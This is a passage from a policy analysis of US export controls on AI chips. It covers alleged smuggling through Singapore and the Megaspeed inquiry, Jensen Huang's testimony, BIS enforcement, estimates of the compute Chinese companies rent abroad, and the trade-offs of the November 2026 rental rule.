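- The $510 million worth of Supermicro servers would hold about 9,000 chips. If they were all B200s, their combined TPP would be about 360 million, or 30 times the limit on rented compute.
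- The whole $2.5 billion order would hold about 44,000 chips, or 22,000 a year over two years.

The largest known case would account for about a sixth of the think tank's median estimate of a year's smuggling, even if every server in the $2.5 billion order went to China, which prosecutors have not said. Either most smuggling goes undetected or the median is too high, and the cases so far do not show which.

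The quantities of smuggled chips matter less for a single training run than for China's total supply. A shipment of 9,000 B200s is enough to train a good model, but the buyer has to bring the chips together and power them, whereas rented chips are already installed and connected. Smuggled chips may also end up spread among many small buyers.

### Megaspeed

The best-known allegations concern Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud provider that both bought chips and rented them out. It was called 7Road International until March 2023, according to Reuters' *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026). Nvidia made it an official cloud partner that year, and over roughly two years it bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips (Bragg, *These are the key players in the Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

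Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, was a director of Megaspeed from March to November 2023. Swiftdata bought the business that November and Huang resigned, but employees told the Wall Street Journal that she kept running it.

Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025 on suspicion of false declarations about server purchases. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the minister said the United States had made no request in the matter.

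On 24 June 2025 BIS officials made a post-shipment check at Megaspeed with Huang present. The Associated Press said the American and Singaporean governments had teamed up for the inspection. But *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), published by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, says that BIS made a voluntary check and that the police interviewed Huang the same day for their own inquiry. The ministry says it had not known until then that American officials were interested in Megaspeed. The police impounded Huang's passport.

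The servers had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether someone had then sent them elsewhere. Declarations made in Singapore could not show this, so the police asked for records from the countries at both ends of the route. Supermicro cooperated only to a limited extent, supplying some of the information they needed. At a meeting on 7 July 2025 Singapore asked US officials for help, and from September it repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. By November 2026 it had received little help.

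American prosecutors may have had a reason not to share evidence. They were probably already investigating people at Supermicro, whom they charged the following March, and investigators rarely share evidence from an open criminal case.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they lacked enough evidence to show that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. Investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue, but none of the six has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

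| Question | Established | Alleged or open |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the servers go? | Companies under investigation exported them through Singapore to Malaysia | Whether anyone then sent them to China |
| Who ran Megaspeed? | Huang held senior posts, and the ministry calls her one of its key controllers | Whether she ran it on behalf of someone else |
| Who used the chips? | Megaspeed rents out computing power | Whether it supplied barred customers, and whether that was illegal at the time |
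| Has a court found a violation? | No | The Commerce and Justice Departments are conducting a criminal investigation |

The December indictment added a possible connection to Megaspeed. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) describes Shao as the head of an unnamed Chinese electronics company who works with Megaspeed. That business relationship does not show that Megaspeed took part in the alleged diversion.

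The Megaspeed investigation covers two kinds of conduct that the law treated differently. If Megaspeed sent chips from Malaysia to China without a licence, it broke US export rules. If it kept them in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese companies, it may not have broken any of those rules before November 2026, even though the same customers could have received the same computing power.

### Nvidia's chief executive and Congress

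Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November 2026 after press reports of affairs with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and with a Nvidia executive. The company reinstated him after 11 days (Betz (2026), in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*). The New York Times had reported that China's intelligence service recruited Alice Huang to gather information about him. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage, according to Koh (2026), in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*.

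House members questioned Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee held a public hearing two days later. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied giving Alice Huang confidential information and said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them.

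That statement is about belief, which is the central question under the knowledge standard in the export rules. Investigators have to establish what Nvidia's staff saw in Megaspeed's orders and what they asked about them. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

Huang told senators that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He thought this happened after server makers had bought the chips and sold complete systems. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about only from recent press coverage. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang replied that the end users were "not my customers" and that identifying them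 was a real problem.

Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. The Senate committee is also examining the government's role, and has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, listed remote access among the ways companies "evade or outright violate" the controls (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Before the November rule, renting computing power abroad usually evaded the controls without violating them, so no penalty applied.

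### What BIS has to spend

BIS had a budget of $191 million in fiscal year 2025, which paid for licensing and rule-writing as well as enforcement. That was about 8 per cent of what Company-1 allegedly spent on servers, and 4 per cent of what Megaspeed spent on Nvidia chips. It was also roughly one cent for every $100 of American goods exports, which were worth about $2 trillion a year, though most of that trade needs no licence.

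The FBI and other agencies add to these resources, and fines and seizures return some money to the government. The shortage of people who can trace a company's owners across several countries or read a data center's records is probably harder to fix.

Small budgets and limited time also tend to steer investigators toward cases that are easy to explain to a jury, such as one with false labels and a warehouse full of dummies. Disputes over who controls a holding company, or how to count computing power, take more resources and are easier to lose.

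### How a rental case would be proved

The November 2026 rule created the first general penalties connected with remote access by Chinese companies, but they apply to exporting or transferring the chips. Anyone who does so for a covered rental without the required licence faces the same prison terms, fines and denial orders as a smuggler.

In the earlier example, a Singapore company asked a Japanese operator for 1,000 H100s for three months. Suppose the operator imports the chips in 2027 and rents them all to the company, whose parent is in Shanghai. To convict the operator, American prosecutors would have to prove several things:

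1. The operator exported the chips, or transferred them to a new use, after the rule took effect.
2. The data center supplied more than 12 million TPP to customers that the rule covers.
3. The Singapore company's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China.
4. The operator knew about the customer and the amount when the chips arrived or changed use.
5. The operator knew that going ahead without a licence was unlawful.

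Import papers would settle the first point and billing records the second. The third would need company registers from Singapore and perhaps other countries. The fourth and fifth would depend on emails, contracts and what staff did or did not ask.

Smugglers often supply this last kind of evidence by inventing company names or moving serial-number stickers, but an operator that rents openly to a Chinese company has nothing to disguise. Its lawyers could point to BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 and to the uncertainty over how to count customers towards the limit. Courts tend to resolve real doubt about what a criminal rule means in the defendant's favour. These arguments would weaken if BIS clarified the limit or warned the operator in writing.

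A civil case would avoid the fifth point but not the fourth, because the rule itself requires knowledge. The maximum penalty would be twice the value of the transaction, so it would depend on which transaction BIS counted. At an assumed $30,000 each, 1,000 H100s cost $30 million, which would allow a penalty of $60 million. The rental is worth only about $4.4 million, which would allow $8.8 million. BIS would have good grounds for using the larger figure, since the licence requirement applies to the chips.

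The Shanghai company would be harder to punish. Export rules apply to people who cause or help with a violation, so BIS could accuse a customer that hid its ownership from the operator. But the customer's managers could stay in China, as the six people in the Megaspeed inquiry have stayed out of Singapore. If the customer rented a machine in Virginia instead, there would be no chip export to charge, though Congress could bring the remote access itself under export controls by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

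A customer who lies to a cloud operator might be committing an offence under local law. Singapore's server prosecutions rest on false statements to suppliers, and a shell company that lied to a Singapore cloud provider about its owners could face a similar charge. That would not help if the operator knew who the owners were and rented to the company anyway.

For these reasons, the first sanctions over rentals will probably be administrative. BIS can refuse an operator's next licence or put the company on the Entity List without proving a crime, and a data center that cannot buy new chips loses its business within a few years. However, a company with no plans to buy more American chips would have much less to fear from these measures than from a fine. BIS has little reason to act against existing operators before their grace period ends on 17 February 2027.

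## What controls on rented compute gain and what they cost

If BIS blocks future chip sales to an operator, the operator's Chinese customers lose access to compute. How much this sets those customers back depends on how much compute they rent and whether they can replace it.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Cloud providers do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, and the US government appears to have no count. Researchers estimate the amount from news reports, company accounts and chip sales. They usually measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. One B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

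King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies had reported, about 670,000 H100-equivalents. For the upper bound, King estimated how much compute was available for rent at all:

1. Chipmakers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and the end of 2025.
2. Without the buyers in China and those that don't run cloud services, about 16 million remain.
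3. The leading American AI laboratories use about 5 million of those, which leaves 11 million.
4. Allowing for smaller and unidentified owners brings the total down to about 9 million.

The upper bound is nearly all the computing power for rent in the world, so Chinese companies cannot be using all of it. King thinks that if the press reports are accurate, the true figure is close to the lower bound. Analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, ran a simulation and estimated about a million.

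The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published the most recent estimate of the compute China rents abroad in October 2026. It put the figure at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). China's total, including smuggled and legally imported chips, would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026) reports the institute's estimate that 24 per cent of the current total is rented abroad and 22 per cent is smuggled.

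| Estimate | Rented compute (H100-equivalents) | Addition to compute in China |
|---|---|---|
| King, reported rentals | 670,000 | About 60% |
| ChinaTalk simulation | About 1 million | At least 80% |
| IFP, 2026 | About 1 million | About 30% |
| IFP forecast for the end of 2027, made before the November rule | 2.8 million | About 47% |

The estimates agree fairly well on rentals but not on what China has at home. If 670,000 is 60 per cent of China's domestic computing power, the domestic base is about 1.1 million, while IFP's is about 3.6 million. IAPS used the 60 per cent figure when it urged the Senate to act, and IFP's figures would halve it. Other counts fall in between. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal and illegal chips from every source, and ChinaTalk later worked backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. Both methods gave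 about 2.8 million, though ChinaTalk acknowledged that the second involved a good deal of guesswork and warned that both might be wrong.

The known contracts are mostly in Asia. Tencent's $1.2 billion Japanese deal was for B200s, according to Tan's paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), so the chips' combined TPP is about 600 million, 50 times the November limit. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) reports a much larger Tencent deal, for 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle in Southeast Asia. If those are as fast as B200s, they have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, more than a third of King's lower bound. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said in July 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had trained models on Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*.

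Figures for 2025 are weaker. ByteDance reportedly set aside $7 billion for rented chips that year, though the company denied it. According to Tom's Hardware's *ByteDance plans to sidestep U.S. sanctions by renting Nvidia GPUs*, that money would rent about 615,000 H100s around the clock for a year at $1.30 an hour each. That is almost as many as King's lower bound for all Chinese companies, so ByteDance probably spent less, paid more per chip, or rented more than the press reported.

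### Does compute limit Chinese laboratories?

The case for controlling rentals rests on two claims: that renting defeats the ban on sales, and that compute is what Chinese laboratories lack.

Chinese developers agree that they lack compute. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after meetings at several Chinese AI companies in spring 2026, concludes that compute shortages were holding them back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. Reuters reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas compute, because Chinese chips could not make up the difference.

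Rented chips probably matter more than their 24 per cent share suggests. People in the data center business told Caijing that many Chinese companies train abroad and run the finished models at home, where slower chips are good enough. If so, rentals would supply much more than a quarter of the compute used for training.

ServerNews reports IFP's estimate that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, yet the best Chinese models trail the American ones by only about 6.5 months. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

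If compute alone determined the gap, it would be wider. Epoch AI estimated that frontier compute grew fivefold a year, and at that rate a sixteenfold increase takes about 21 months (ln 16 ÷ ln 5 = 1.72 years). The comparison is loose because the sixteenfold figure is for two countries, not two laboratories, but something has saved Chinese developers roughly a year. IFP gives much of the credit to distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model on a large scale, and China rejects such accusations.

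Washington could therefore widen the gap by restricting distillation as well as compute. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind and names limits on both as pressures, along with the immaturity of Chinese chips and their software. If the models do fall that far behind, it will be hard to say which of these factors was responsible.

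The value of a few extra months' lead depends on how quickly AI takes over its own development. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If that process soon becomes fully automatic, whoever gets there first might gain a decisive lead, and a few months would matter a great deal. If its effects arrive gradually, a few months would matter much less. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls take the first view, and Jensen Huang takes the second. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, places this disagreement at the centre of the debate.

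Rhodium also modelled two policies. In one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent compute only from the large American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use from all sources.

| Policy | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows quickly |
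|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would also double the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12. The benefit is large in the first years and then depends on how many chips Chinese factories can make. Rhodium modeled changes to three policies at once, so its figures don't isolate the effect of rentals.

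By a rough estimate from IFP's forecast, China's total at the end of 2027 would be 6.0 million H100-equivalents without any rented compute, instead of 8.8 million. That is about a third less, but still 30 per cent more than China had a year earlier.

### What companies did after earlier restrictions

That estimate assumes Chinese companies would not replace what they lost, but after each earlier restriction they found another source. The Financial Times reported in March 2023, five months after the first chip rule, that iFlytek, a voice recognition company on the Entity List since 2019, was renting Nvidia A100s. Slashdot's summary of the article, *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*, adds that other companies bought chips through subsidiaries. BIS closed the subsidiary route that November, and rentals abroad grew.

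Chinese companies also bought weaker Nvidia products. China Money Network reports that they bought workstation cards that comply with the export rules, such as the RTX Pro 6000D, for simpler work. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* (2026) puts the total at a million. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than two million of the next model.

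In early November 2026, before the government acted, Nvidia told its foreign cloud partners to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue from customers outside China. One provider said this would "definitely hurt business" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The black-market price of a rack of B300 chips rose to $2.8 million (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*).

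Chinese companies hurried to sign new rentals because they expected Washington to tighten the rules, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Moonshot looked at data centers in Europe, mainly to run its models but also to train them (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*). The restrictions have left Chinese companies with sources of compute that are more expensive or less useful for training.

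### Renting compared with selling

Some people who want to limit China's access to compute would still rather see Chinese companies rent chips than buy them, because a seller cannot take back a chip the way a provider can close an account. The threat of closure also gives Washington leverage over companies that depend on rentals. Washington would lose that leverage if they built data centers at home.

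Washington has hardly used this advantage. BIS began to map how Chinese companies rent computing power abroad only in August 2026, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), more than three years after the press reported iFlytek's rentals. Closing an account also affects only the customer's next model, because the customer has already copied home any model it has finished training.

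Current policy on chip sales also weakens the control on rentals. The roughly 880,000 H200-class chips that BIS approved for Chinese buyers would provide almost as much processing power as Chinese companies are thought to rent. Few of those chips have shipped. If they all did, Chinese companies would own enough compute to replace most of what the November rule might take away.

Spending figures don't, for now, support another argument for rentals, that customers who rent abroad build less at home. China Money Network reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could together invest about $104 billion in 2026, more than double the previous year. DeepSeek and Zhipu are reportedly building data centers with Huawei chips. China's chipmakers and their foreign factories will supply about 3.5 million chips this year, while demand exceeds 5 million. When chipmakers can sell everything they make,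 customers who go abroad don't reduce their sales, but that could change if supply catches up with demand.

Renting out chips can bring in more revenue than selling them. Tencent's Japanese contract works out at $80,000 per chip, compared with about $56,000 to buy one at the $450,000 assumed earlier for an eight-chip server, although the rental price also has to cover electricity, buildings and staff. An American cloud company would keep the extra revenue in the United States, but Tencent's contract sends it to a Japanese provider that had to buy American chips first.

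The Carnegie Endowment paper warns that restricting only foreign rentals encourages Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. The November rule restricts only foreign rentals. Chinese companies can also legally build their own data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out. In Rhodium's first scenario, the purpose of the policy is to move Chinese companies' computing to the United States. If the purpose is instead to limit how much compute Chinese developers have, this move would defeat it, though American officials could see more of what the customers did.

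### Do restrictions speed up Chinese chipmakers?

Nvidia opposes the restrictions for other reasons. The Associated Press quotes Jensen Huang as saying that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". He complained in 2025 that a $50 billion market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry".

Chinese companies had 41 per cent of China's AI server market in 2025 and Nvidia had 55 per cent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*. eWeek notes that unreliable American supply gives Chinese makers larger orders and more feedback from engineers. The large Chinese internet companies are turning to chips designed for particular tasks (Cao 2026, *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip*). Huawei has brought its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward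 by three quarters to early 2027.

Market share in China doesn't measure how much compute the chips provide. ServerNews cites an Epoch AI estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4 per cent of the combined computing power of those Nvidia ships worldwide. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated the same ratio under assumptions deliberately generous to Huawei, with its output rising from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027. The ratio still fell from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, because Nvidia's chips were improving and selling faster. Cottier's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) found that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee.

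Supply constraints, not weak demand, hold Huawei back. Its manufacturer, SMIC, is stuck on an older generation of chipmaking because the United States and its allies restrict exports of the equipment it needs to advance. Epoch AI regards the shortage of high-bandwidth memory as the main obstacle to higher output. More customers would not solve either problem quickly, so a ban on rentals is unlikely to speed up Huawei much in the next year or two. Over five or ten years, guaranteed customers would help pay for the research and factories that might solve them, so Huang's argument is stronger over that period.

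Huang also assumes that China would stay dependent if American companies could sell freely. Beijing has slowed imports of H200s that Washington had approved, and Rhodium describes it as deliberately giving up American chips to make China self-reliant, though Chinese companies still try to buy Nvidia products. If Beijing is restricting imports to help its own industry, it will probably continue whether or not Washington permits the sales.

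### How many sellers there are

Refusing a buyer matters only if the buyer cannot go to another seller. In the 1990s, a few American and Japanese companies made specialised supercomputers, but a laboratory that could not get one could link ordinary computers, which hundreds of sellers around the world supplied.

AI chips have far fewer sellers. King's total of 20 million H100-equivalents comes from four American companies: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. A few American cloud companies own about 80 per cent of it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Google alone has almost 4 million H100-equivalents of chips it designed itself. Nvidia sold both the restricted chips and the workstation cards that Chinese companies bought as a substitute.

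There are many more data center operators. Malaysia alone has approved 117 projects, so a Chinese customer that one operator turns away can try another. Controlling the chips avoids this problem because operators in Japan, Malaysia and Europe all depend on the same American suppliers. Nvidia's 51 per cent rule changed the terms for its cloud partners in several countries at once without any new law, which no computer maker in the 1990s could have done.

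Non-American providers could take over the business only with non-American chips. At present those come from Huawei and other Chinese makers, which cannot meet demand at home. If these makers began to export in large numbers, American refusals would become much less effective. Refusals are already less effective against customers who can rent in the United States, because the American cloud companies, the largest sellers, are still allowed to serve them there.

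### Costs to American companies and host countries

IFP expected Chinese rentals to grow by 1.8 million H100-equivalents between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. That is 720,000 B200s, which would cost about $40 billion at the server price used above. Nvidia would lose that revenue only if it couldn't sell the chips to other customers, which it can do when demand elsewhere exceeds supply.

Operators in Southeast Asia cannot move their buildings and power connections. According to Caijing, contracted data center capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, grew from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300 by mid-2026. Tan writes that much of the compute in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years. American cloud companies are also exposed because they are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and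 Thailand.

Singapore's loss is harder to measure because about 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue is billed there, but almost all of the chips go elsewhere. The loss would fall mainly on companies that finance, trade and manage data centres in neighbouring countries.

Some of these costs have begun to appear. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Dell and Supermicro could not deliver servers that customers there had already ordered. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for such projects. DAMAC, an Emirati company that reportedly supplies Alibaba with compute, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect, according to 정.

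### The first weeks of the November rule

These reports show what companies expect, but give little evidence of whether the rule works. Operators with existing Chinese customers are in their grace period until February 2027, so none has yet had to end a rental. There is also no public count of licences requested, granted or refused.

A fall in Malaysian investment would not show how much the control on rentals contributed, because several other things happened in the same month. Nvidia imposed its 51 per cent rule before the government acted, and on 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List. Nvidia was also preparing for hearings in Congress and had its own reasons to be cautious. The halt in shipments could be a response to the licence requirement for the five named countries, which applies to all customers.

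Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but is having difficulty finishing it. 정 links this to the loss of overseas compute. But the licence requirement was only about a week old when the report appeared, so Nvidia's quota or the halted deliveries are more likely causes.

The next Chinese models will not settle the question either. Companies that rushed to sign rentals before the rule may have enough compute for several months, and any model released this winter will have been trained mostly on chips rented earlier. Outsiders can check Moonshot's forecast that its releases will slow from every six months to every year or more, but a slowdown would not be visible before about August 2027, six months after the grace period ends.
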